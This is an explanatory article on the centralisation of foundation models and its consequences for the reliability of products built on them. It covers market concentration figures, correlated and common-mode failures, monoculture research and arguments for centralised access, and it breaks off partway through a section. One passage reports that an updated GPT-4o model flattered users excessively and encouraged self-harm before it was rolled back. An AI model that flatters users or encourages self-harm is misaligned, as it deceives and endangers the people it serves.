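# Centralisation of foundation models and the trustworthiness of the systems built on them

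## How a few models came to sit under many products

Centralisation of foundation models means that most AI products depend on a few large models and the few companies that supply them. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that many products reuse, either as it stands or after some adaptation. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A 2021 Stanford University report introduced the term "foundation model", but policy documents more often use "general-purpose AI". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that developers frequently adapt to particular fields.

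Relying on a few foundation models affects trust because a fault, attack, update or shutdown at one supplier can affect thousands of products at once. Researchers disagree about the consequences. Some think shared models turn ordinary failures into systemic ones. Others think a few well-guarded models are safer than many poorly guarded ones. A third group thinks trustworthiness has to be shown for each deployed system, whatever model it runs on. Following this dispute requires some knowledge of how the products are built.

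### From the chip to the patient

A hospital that wants to stop booking appointments by hand might buy a scheduling agent from a firm of twenty people. The firm cannot afford to train a large model, so it rents one.

The supply chain behind the hospital's purchase begins with chipmaking. According to Akimitsu (2026), an economist's measurement of each layer of the industry, published in *Artificial Intelligence*, one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, one firm does close to ninety per cent of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and three firms supply essentially all of the high-bandwidth memory. Cloud companies fill data centres with the finished chips. The supplier, meaning the company that trains a foundation model and serves or releases it, uses such data centres first to train the model and then to run it whenever a customer sends a request.

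Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Suppliers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and sell access over the network. Suppliers of open-weight models publish them, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Either way, a small firm normally sends text to someone else's computers, gets text back, and pays by the token, a fragment of a word.

The firm next adapts the model, either by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples from the field) or by leaving the weights unchanged and writing a prompt, a set of instructions sent with every request ("offer the earliest slot in the right clinic; never double-book a scanner"). The firm then writes the agent software around the model. An agent takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code runner or, here, the hospital's calendar. The software sends the model the prompt,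 the patient's message and a list of available tools. The model returns a request to use one of them, such as looking up free slots in cardiology. The software carries out the lookup, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again, until the booking is finished. Permissions limit what the agent can do with its tools, so it can write to the calendar and send text messages but cannot open a medical record.

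This loop uses the underlying model heavily. OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from dozens of developers, sorts its customers' accounts by whether they behave like agents or like people typing. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agent-like accounts averaged 112 turns per conversation and called a tool in 80% of requests, while the human-like accounts averaged 6 turns and called a tool in 1% of requests.

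The booking clerk and the patient may never learn which model handled the request. The hospital's agent is a downstream system, a product built on a foundation model by someone other than the model's trainers.

### Why the structure concentrates

The standard economic account, *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), separates three costs. Training is a large fixed cost that a supplier pays before the first sale. The paper cites an estimate of over $100 million for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Fine-tuning costs far less, and the customer, such as a hospital, often already has the necessary data. Answering each additional request costs very little.

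The average cost of a request is F/q + c, where F is the fixed cost, q is the number of requests and c is the cost of answering one. If training costs $100 million, it adds ten cents to each request when spread over a billion requests, but only a tenth of a cent when spread over a hundred billion. Because of these economies of scale, a newcomer with few customers cannot match the price of an incumbent with many, even if its engineers are just as good. Vipra and Korinek add that there are economies of scope, because the same model can plan a holiday and find errors in code, so one company can serve both markets more cheaply than two companies with a model each. Scarce computing power, scarce researchers, private data and trade secrets make it even harder for newcomers to compete.

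They concluded from this that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one producer can supply the market most cheaply because a second would have to pay for the same training again. They expected fierce competition among less capable models, which are cheaper to make and many of which are free to download.

The market for running language models is concentrated, though it has not become a monopoly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices in that market, reports that OpenAI's share fell from 65% at the start of 2023 to 34% three years later, while the combined share of the four largest firms fell from about 95% to 81%. The number of serious suppliers has grown, but the market still has the structure one would expect from Vipra and Korinek's cost argument, with a few companies able to pay for training and many others renting models from them.

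### How concentrated use is now

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in per cent. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market with four equal firms scores 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. United States agencies now treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

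Akimitsu's measure, dated 3 August 2026, is the most recent independent one to cover the whole chain. It counts usage on OpenRouter for the model layer.

| Layer | Index (Akimitsu) | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Frontier-model usage | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

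On these figures, models are the least concentrated layer, and the real bottlenecks are in the hardware. This is a useful corrective but a limited one, because a shortage of chip packaging slows the building of new data centres without causing errors in systems already in use, whereas a defect in a model can make an existing scheduling agent book the wrong patient the same day.

The figure for models also depends heavily on what one counts. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the index fell 54% in three years, from 4,558 in early 2023 to roughly 2,090. The study calls that "moderately concentrated", using an older threshold of 2,500. By Akimitsu's threshold of 1,800, the market is still highly concentrated, and the index is nearly double Akimitsu's own figure. OpenRouter data probably make the market look less concentrated than it is. The platform's selling point is that a buyer can switch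 models by changing one string, as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes, so it attracts customers who like to switch and misses those who contract directly with a single supplier.

How concentrated the market looks depends on whether usage is measured in tokens or money. In the week of 23 November 2026, open-weight models handled 78% of the tokens on OpenRouter, up from 31% a year earlier, yet closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the spending. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), using OpenRouter data up to April 2026, found that concentration among developers had risen by 72% when weighted by dollars. At Vercel, a web hosting company that runs a similar gateway, the top four American laboratories took 95% of spending in June 2026, and Anthropic alone took 61% of spending on 32% of tokens, according to Vercel's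 *AI Gateway production index July 2026* (2026). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that downloads of open models on the sharing platform Hugging Face have become less concentrated since early 2024. Together, these findings look much like the split Vipra and Korinek predicted between a crowded field of cheap models and a few suppliers where customers pay for the best.

Averages over all uses also hide concentration in particular kinds of work, such as the hospital's. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, broke down OpenRouter's 2025 traffic by type of task and found that a small number of commercial providers dominated some types, including health-related and legal work.

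Token use and spending don't measure how many systems are built on a model or what is at stake in them. A wrongly booked appointment, for example, uses very few tokens. Counts of organisations and products are better measures, and they show more dependence. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a catalogue of deployed agents, found that nearly all of them rely on three families of models. In finance, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 63% of firms run internal workflows on external foundation models. OpenAI was a provider to 76% of firms, Google to 57% and Anthropic to 35%. These shares total well over 100%, so many firms use more than one supplier, but they don't show whether any single system could fall back on a second.

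The newest figures of this kind come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it runs with the Financial Conduct Authority. Outside companies supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024, as reported by Wraight (2026) in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. This figure measures outsourcing but doesn't show how many suppliers the firms used. For cloud and computing power, three suppliers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). About 100 firms completed the questionnaire, and all the answers are self-reported. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the top three suppliers' share at 73% for cloud and 44% for models, so cloud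 supply was already more concentrated than model supply two years ago.

### Trust, and the ways it fails

A system is trustworthy to the degree that it is reliable, secure, predictable and accountable in use. For the scheduling agent, reliability means putting the right patient in the right clinic as often as the hospital needs. Security means a stranger cannot cancel someone else's operation by sending the agent a deceptive message. Predictability means the agent will treat the same request next month as it does today, and staff know what it does when it is unsure. Accountability means that after a mistake, the hospital can find out what happened and someone is responsible for fixing it.

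The small firm controls only part of this, since it writes the prompt and sets the permissions but the supplier controls the weights. Accountability suffers most visibly. Wraight reports that in the British survey, 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had bought, compared with 77% for those they had built, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts.

Engineers call a component a single point of failure if its failure stops or corrupts everything that depends on it. If the agent can call only one model, that model is a single point of failure for the hospital's bookings. A common-mode failure happens when several supposedly separate components fail from one shared cause. Suppose the firm adds a second model to check the first one's bookings, but both misread the same clinical abbreviation because they learned it from the same carelessly written web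 pages. The second model would then miss the first one's mistake.

A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one cause can make most of them fail together. If a thousand hospitals each use an agent that fails on one day in a hundred, and the failures are independent, about ten hospitals have trouble on a typical day, and their neighbours can help. If the agents fail only when a model they all share fails, the average is still ten a day, but all thousand hospitals have trouble on the same day and none do on the other ninety-nine. A hospital cannot tell from its own record which of these cases it is in.

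The way a system fails matters as much as the number of systems that fail with it. When the supplier's service goes down, the agent stops, and the clerk notices within minutes and picks up the telephone. In a silent failure, the system keeps running but gives wrong or harmful output. For example, an update to the model might lead the agent to read "review in six weeks" as "review within six weeks". Every booking would look normal, and the error would surface only when the clinics overflowed. 凤凰网 gives a financial example in which a supplier's faulty software update causes the trading systems of several institutions to miscalculate risk at the same time.

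### Three kinds of shared dependence

Two downstream systems can depend on the same thing in three ways, which do not always go together.

Two hospitals' agents may run on the same model even if they come from different firms and use different prompts. If so, they share the same weights and the same blind spots. This can happen even when the agents run in separate data centres, because each can host its own copy of an open-weight model. A flaw in the weights is then present in both copies, although an outage at one data centre leaves the other working.

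Products built on different models may still share a supplier or a cloud. One hospital may use a supplier's large model and another its small one, but a billing fault, a stolen password or a change in the terms of service can cut off both. Rival models can sit in the same cloud company's data centres, and a marketplace such as OpenRouter becomes a shared dependence for customers who reach every model through it. British regulators have so far concentrated on this kind of dependence. Wraight reports that the four companies the Treasury has designated as critical to the financial system are Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. A paper the European Central Bank published on 18 November 2026, summarised in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), also found that institutions could face shared risks even when they used AI for different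 tasks.

Finally, different models from different suppliers in different clouds may still be built with similar data and methods. Suppliers train on much of the same public text and read the same research. Some also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, which can pass on habits as well as skills. Contracts, invoices and market shares don't show this similarity. Nine suppliers with equal market shares would score about 1,100 on the concentration index however similar their models were.

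## The view that shared models make failures systemic

Researchers who think shared models make failures systemic start from the observation that a product built on a foundation model inherits the model's flaws along with its capabilities. Nobody can list those flaws beforehand, because training produces behaviour that no engineer wrote.

These researchers also doubt that buyers will fix the problem. A hospital picks the model that works best for its own patients. Picking the same model as every other hospital makes a nationwide failure slightly worse, but other people bear nearly all of that added harm. Vipra and Korinek treat the danger as an externality, meaning a harm that falls on people outside the transaction, and conclude that regulators have to intervene.

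### From Windows to foundation models

The argument is older than foundation models. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and five other computer security specialists (2003) made it about Microsoft Windows, which accounted for 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. They pointed to Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) that had spread very quickly through Windows computers. The worms "did not have to guess much about the target computers", because nearly all of them had the same weaknesses.

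Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversity. Redundancy means keeping spares, such as a backup generator. It works well against random faults, because two machines rarely break at once for unrelated reasons, but it does little against an attack that exploits a flaw shared by the original and the spare. Diversity means using different kinds of computer and operating system, much as a farmer grows several crops so that one blight cannot destroy the whole harvest. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government, and added that their comments would apply to any company with similar dominance.

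*CyberInsecurity* was advocacy as well as analysis. Its publisher was the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had long campaigned against Microsoft's monopoly, although the association said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Some of the trouble came from poor maintenance rather than uniformity. When Slammer struck, a patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for six months. The 50% cap is not derived from anything, and it would still let one flaw stop half an industry.

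Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting firm @Stake after the report appeared. In 2006 Microsoft announced that it would add code-scrambling to Windows Vista so that copies would differ between machines (eWeek, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006). A dominant supplier can therefore add some diversity without giving up market share. Copies of a foundation model, by contrast, normally have identical weights.

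The Stanford report that coined the term "foundation model", *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), brought the argument into AI under the name homogenisation. It describes AI developers sharing more and more of their work over thirty years. In the 1990s they began to use the same learning algorithms, though each trained them on separate data. From about 2010 they also shared neural network designs, and with foundation models they share the trained model itself. By 2021 almost all the best language systems were adaptations of a handful of models such as BERT and T5. An improvement or a defect in one of these models could carry over to every system built on it. Bommasani and colleagues compare such a defect to a manufacturing fault in a part used in many makes of car.

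A foundation model has no list of purposes that engineers can test it against, as they can test a car part against its specification, and some of its abilities surprise even the people who trained it. For these reasons, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that "aggressive homogenization through these models is risky business". They also expected shared data to produce shared errors in models that different teams had trained separately. Their example was ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Models trained on it often relied on background textures such as green grass to recognise a cow.

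Much of this was conjecture in 2021. Bommasani and colleagues asked for research on how far shared data would cause uniform failures, and wrote that "Homogenization is not inevitable". Some of the same researchers ran a test a year later in *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022). They measured how often the same person gets a bad outcome from every system, and divided that by the rate expected if the systems' failures were unrelated. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their errors are unrelated, 1 applicant in 1,000 will be wrongly rejected by all three. If 20 in 1,000 are wrongly rejected by all three, the measure is 20.

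Training the systems on the same data reliably raised this measure across three datasets. Building them on the same foundation model did not always raise it, and the result depended on how developers adapted the model. Linear probing, which freezes the model and trains only a small final layer on top of it, consistently gave more uniform outcomes than fine-tuning the whole model. These results qualify the claim that adapted models inherit every flaw. They are less reassuring for the hospital's scheduling agent if it runs on unchanged weights with a prompt, because that is closer to the frozen case. The experiments used CLIP and RoBERTa, which are small by today's standards, and did not cover agents.

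### How shared errors limit the value of numbers

Suppose a hospital asks N models how long an operation will last and averages their answers. Each model's error has variance s², which measures how widely the error scatters around its mean. Any two models' errors have correlation r, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) treats each model's tendency to err as the sum of a factor common to all the models and noise of its own, which makes r the common factor's share of the variance.

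The variance of the average error is

(1/N²) × [N s² + N(N − 1) r s²] = (1 − r)s²/N + r s²

The square brackets contain one variance for each of the N models and one covariance, r s², for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. After simplification, the term (1 − r)s²/N shrinks towards zero as the hospital adds models. The term r s² doesn't contain N, so adding models doesn't reduce it. If r is 0.5, the variance with a million models is still about half that of a single model.

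M independent models would give a variance of s²/M. Setting this equal to the expression above yields the number of independent models that would do as well as N correlated ones:

M = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

*The Universe of Universes* (2026) uses this formula for groups of language models. As N grows, M approaches 1/r, so any number of models with a correlation of 0.5 count as no more than two independent models. Survey statisticians have long made the same correction, because ten people from one village provide less information about a country than ten from different villages.

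*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applied the correction to five language models that voted on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. Their votes had a correlation of about 0.52, so the five models were equivalent to roughly 1.6 independent ones. This correlation probably overstates the problem because it was calculated from all the votes, and models also agree when they are right.

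The formula can also understate the problem. If every model always underestimates how long operations take by ten minutes, the error is constant, so it adds nothing to the variance and averaging does not remove it.

### A hundred hospitals

The same reasoning applies to products that either work or fail. If the earlier example had 100 hospitals, whose agents each fail on 1% of days, an average of one hospital would be in trouble each day. The table shows how often many would be in trouble at once under four different causes.

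| Cause of the failures | Average correlation | Effective number of hospitals | Days with ten or more failing | Days with all 100 failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated faults | 0 | 100 | 1 in 13 million | practically none |
| One shared fault causes every failure | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| One shared fault causes a tenth of each hospital's failures | 0.10 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
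| Ten suppliers with ten hospitals each; a supplier's fault hits all ten | 0.09 | 10 | 1 in 10 | practically none |

Ten or more of the 100 hospitals would fail together about once in 36,000 years if their faults were unrelated, but all 100 would fail together three or four times a year if a shared fault caused every failure. Even if only a tenth of each hospital's failures came from a shared fault, all 100 would still fail together about once in three years.

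The two lower rows of the table have nearly the same average pairwise correlation but very different worst days. With ten suppliers, ten-hospital failures are common and a national failure is almost impossible. A rare universal fault makes ten-hospital failures unlikely but can cause a national one. Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlation does not determine how often every model fails at once. In tests of 67 models on mathematics problems, Chen also found that joint failures were more than twice as common as the correlations predicted. The effective number is therefore a good guide to how much averaging helps, but not to how bad the worst day can be.

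If the average number of failures is the same, the size of the worst day sometimes doesn't matter. When the agent's failure means that a clerk has to resend some letters, failures at 100 hospitals on one day do about as much harm as a failure at one hospital on each of 100 days.

Whether hospitals share a fault matters a great deal when they rely on one another as substitutes. Suppose neighbouring hospitals can take in the patients of up to five failed hospitals. Failures from unrelated faults would exceed this capacity by about one hospital-day every four or five years, while failures from one shared fault would exceed it by about 347 hospital-days a year. Substitutes also can't help in a silent failure, because nobody knows to call on them.

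The worst day also matters when harm grows faster than the number of failures, as when delayed ambulances hold up others. If doubling the number of failed hospitals quadruples the damage, the single shared fault does about fifty times as much damage over the long run as unrelated faults.

### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

In the hospital example, the harm occurs only if something breaks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) found that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when it works as intended and is more accurate than the alternative.

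In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm. The algorithm's ranking is more accurate, but both firms receive the same one if both use it. The firms hire in random order. The first hires the top candidate on its list, and the second hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its own list.

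A small case shows what happens. Take three candidates worth 100, 50 and 0. Let the rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the two kinds that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.5 for the firms' own evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm, an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. A firm can then expect to hire someone of the following value:

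| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| The algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

If both firms start with their own evaluators, each expects 62.1. If one firm switches to the algorithm, its figure rises to 63.8 and its rival's falls to 61.4. The rival can then raise its figure to 61.8 by switching too. After that, neither firm gains by switching back alone, but both are worse off than when they started.

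A shared algorithm puts the second firm at a disadvantage when the first firm's hire was a mistake. Suppose the first firm hires the middle of three candidates, leaving the best and the worst. A fresh ranking by the second firm's own evaluator would put the best above the worst 76% of the time. Although the algorithm is more accurate overall, if both firms use its list, the next name is the best candidate only 68% of the time, because the list already contains a mistake.

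Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the result under two conditions. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off overall. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey longer.

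The losses in their examples are modest. In one case with three candidates, the firms lose about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. The range in which the paradox occurs can also be narrow. In the case above, an algorithm that put the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time would leave both firms better off. Some assumptions about errors remove the harm. Under the Plackett-Luce model, another standard description of noisy rankings, sharing makes no difference. In one simulated case with 15 candidates, the second firm did better with the shared list than with an equally accurate independent one.

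A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026), proves a limit on the loss. For any number of firms and rankings, firms acting in their own interest achieve at least half of the best possible total. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) Kleinberg and colleagues regard the result as reassuring, but it requires that no candidate has negative value and that, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to order them correctly as wrongly. If rankings can violate the second condition without limit, the loss is also unlimited. An algorithm that systematically undervalues a capable group violates that condition, and Bommasani and colleagues were worried about this kind of flaw.

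This result may not fully carry over to language models. The paradox depends on competition for scarce candidates, but two hospitals booking their own patients don't compete in this way, and one hospital's wrong booking takes nothing from the other. Customers of a language model also don't all get the same list, since their prompts differ and the model's answers vary from one run to the next. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model assumes that the firms' own evaluators make fully independent errors, whereas real recruiters often share prejudices. The two researchers did not study language models, and their theorem doesn't show that using one makes decisions worse, but it does show that testing a model on its own can miss a harm that comes from sharing it. They add that this harm may be hard to notice, because it can persist at a low level without any sudden failure.

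In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with a single dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. The answer depends on the source of the errors. If they come from chance in the training process, retraining on the same data can help, and for a class of stable training methods the risk of joint failure falls exponentially with the number of models.

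Retraining on the same data doesn't fix errors caused by a gap in that data. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual but good qualifications. A sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on the sample may then reject everyone in the group. A sample of 5,000 cuts the chance to 0.7%. The mathematics concerns simple yes-or-no classifiers, but it gives a reason to expect that even models that look different will share blind spots.

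### The current statement of the risk

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies the argument to agents. It predicts that a small number of similar models will power many agents, which would then share security holes, biases and ways of failing. Overlapping training data and distillation could make the problem worse.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, contains the most broadly backed version of this view. Bengio and colleagues write that a few models, most of them from the United States and China, now underpin applications that affect billions of people in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a single vulnerability can cause failures in several sectors at once. They warn that models from different developers could also fail together, because they may process information in similar ways.

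They also explain why such faults are hard to catch and repair. Developers and regulators struggle to keep track of everything a model is used for, so they cannot test it thoroughly for every use before release. Fixing a model after release disrupts the organisations that depend on it.

Bengio and colleagues discuss all this among the institutional obstacles to managing AI, alongside slow legislation and the difficulty of international cooperation. They describe how a fault could spread but do not estimate how often that has happened or how much damage it has done. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), acknowledged that there was little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI.

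## The view that a few well-guarded models are safer than many

People who favour a few well-guarded models expect a large supplier's model to fail less often than anything a small developer could build or run alone, and they expect the supplier to notice and repair failures sooner. They therefore reject the assumption, usual in arguments against shared models, that a shared model fails as often as each of the separate models it replaces.

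Schneier (2010) gave an early statement of this view in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, although he was one of seven people who had attacked the Windows monoculture in 2003. He found three flaws in their argument. First, they had overlooked how much computers running the same software still differ in their firewalls, virus scanners and updates. The Storm worm, for example, infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, they had played down the burden of diversity. A company that runs both Windows and Linux needs expertise in both, and Schneier thought one system locked down by experts was far more secure than two set up by less skilled staff. Third, two or three varieties of software offer little of the protection that farmers get from hundreds of varieties of potato.

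Schneier adds that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part, so diversity gives attackers more ways in. If each of ten different systems has a 1% chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. This is a serious objection to diversity within one hospital, where a break-in at one machine can give access to the rest, but a weaker objection to diversity between hospitals, because a breach at one leaves the others running.

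Airlines face a similar choice when they standardise their fleets. Dave Aucsmith pointed out in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003) that they do this to save on buying and maintaining aircraft, although a single design defect could then ground every plane. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defends a middle course, in which everyone uses the same software but each copy automatically varies in ways that hinder attackers. Foundation models do not yet have an equivalent in general use.

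The economies of scale that produce a few large suppliers also make it more affordable for them to protect their models. Testing a model, guarding its weights against theft and watching for misuse are largely fixed costs, like training. If a supplier with 10,000 customers spent $20 million a year on this work, the cost would be $2,000 per customer. The twenty-person firm behind the hospital's scheduling agent could not afford even a tenth of the $20 million.

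A supplier that can afford protection may still buy too little of it, since its customers and their patients bear most of the harm when the protection fails. A model that thousands of products use is also a more valuable target. Schneier and Aucsmith argued from experience with operating systems and aircraft, and neither measured how much more reliable a large supplier's product was.

### Fixing a flaw once and withdrawing access

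A supplier that keeps its model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) makes a general case for releasing AI this way. Under structured access, people use a model through an interface and never receive a copy, so the supplier can decide who uses it and for what, watch for abuse, block offenders, change the rules and remove abilities that turn out to be dangerous. When OpenAI first offered GPT-3 through such an interface, it allowed uses such as keyword extraction, banned others such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case.

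Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a model is a poor substitute for controlling access to it. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they released it without the code needed to generate text. Users couldn't generate anything with it unless they found replacement code online, after which they could use it without restriction.

Central control lets a developer withdraw a faulty model from all its users. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published that model's weights. But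 central control also meant that the faulty update had reached every user in the first place. Customers can lose a working model just as suddenly, as they did when Anthropic disabled two Claude models in June 2026 after a government order that Khawam (2026) describes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

Shevlane responds to the objection that structured access gives AI companies too much power by arguing that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also argues that open release does less to spread power than people suppose, because it leaves each user free to use the technology but gives nobody a say in how others use it. He compares open release to selling handcuffs to everyone, which would not give everyone the power to make arrests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) likewise proposes outside control,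 with regulators instead of developers running a system of access tiers.

### Few firms to inspect

Concentration also makes supervision easier, because a regulator can inspect five suppliers but not every firm that writes a prompt. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an influential early case for supervising the developers of the most capable models, which it called frontier models. Using such a model costs far less than training one, so far more people could misuse it than could build it. Dangerous abilities might also appear unexpectedly and reach users whom nobody had thought to regulate. Inspecting only hospitals, banks and other sensitive sectors would therefore not be enough.

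Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers report to regulators, assess risks before release, keep checking their models afterwards and let outside experts examine them. They also discussed requiring developers to hold a licence. Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which such rules would cover, although according to the paper, contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it.

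Some proposals would make the field more concentrated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a US-led partnership between governments and companies that would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. A project with a clear lead would have less reason to cut corners on safety. The paper concedes that this would concentrate power further and would need strong oversight from Congress and the courts.

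The number of firms to inspect may not stay small. Anderljung and colleagues themselves note that users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online within a week of its restricted release. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting it to imitate ChatGPT. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a temporary "governance window", in which large developers are far enough ahead for targeted rules to work. It also warns that small groups can gather power and influence during this window.

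Inspecting only the suppliers would also miss part of the risk. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) warns that rules aimed only at general-purpose developers could give a "free pass" to specialist firms that use the technology in risky ways. In the hospital's case, the small firm, not the supplier, decides whether the scheduling agent can cancel operations without asking a clerk.

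### How reliable a shared model has to be

Both sides can agree on a calculation even if they disagree about the numbers to put into it. In the earlier example of 100 hospitals, separate agents that each fail independently on 1% of days cause an average of one failure a day in total. A shared model that fails on a proportion p of days takes down all 100 hospitals each time, so it causes an average of 100p failures a day. If harm equals the number of failures, the two arrangements do equal harm when p is 1%, and sharing does less harm when p is lower.

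The result changes if harm equals the square of the number of hospitals failing at once. For N separate agents that each fail on a proportion q of days, the expected harm is the variance of the number of failures plus the square of its mean:

Nq(1 − q) + N²q² = 0.99 + 1 = 1.99

The shared model's expected harm is N²p, or 10,000p, which equals the separate agents' expected harm when p = 0.0199%. To match them, the shared model would have to fail about fifty times less often than each separate agent, or one day in nearly fourteen years.

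That threshold depends on how good and how independent the separate agents are. The table keeps the squared harm and changes one assumption at a time.

| The 100 separate agents | Expected harm per day | The shared model breaks even if it fails on |
|---|---|---|
| Fail on 1% of days, independently | 1.99 | 0.02% of days |
| Fail on 1% of days, with a correlation of 0.1 | 11.79 | 0.12% of days |
| Fail on 5% of days, independently | 29.75 | 0.30% of days |

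If small developers make poor agents, or if their agents already tend to fail together, a shared model doesn't need to be nearly as reliable to match the safety of separate ones. It must be far more reliable if neighbouring hospitals can absorb the patients of up to five failed ones, so that only failures beyond the fifth do harm. In that case, if each hospital's separate agent failed independently on 1% of days, the shared model would have to fail no more than about once in 420 years.

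Faster repair can reduce the proportion of time lost, just as rarer failure can. A target of 0.02% allows about an hour and three-quarters of lost time a year, so a supplier that restores service within minutes could meet it despite several outages. Silent failures make the target much harder to meet, because lost time counts from when the model starts giving wrong answers. One misreading of "review in six weeks" that went unnoticed for a week would use up almost a century's allowance.

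### A defence of using one algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defends shared algorithms on different grounds. Raghavan and a co-author had proved in 2021 that firms can end up worse off by sharing a more accurate algorithm. The 2026 paper focuses on hiring. It compares monoculture with polyculture, in which firms use different algorithms, and considers three objections to monoculture.

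The best-known objection is that a shared algorithm will exclude the same people everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. Once the first firm hires its favourite, the next firm has to choose someone lower on the list, so the first firm's runner-up may well get that job. Different algorithms can also exclude people, since a candidate whom every firm ranks second may get no job if each firm has a different favourite.

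If nothing is known about the algorithms used in hiring, and every ranking is equally likely, a shared algorithm is no more likely than many different ones to exclude a whole social group. Suppose 100 candidates, ten of them from one minority, apply for 90 jobs. A single algorithm that ranks those ten last leaves them all jobless. It seems unlikely that 90 different algorithms would all rank them last, but the ten can also miss out without coming last on every list.

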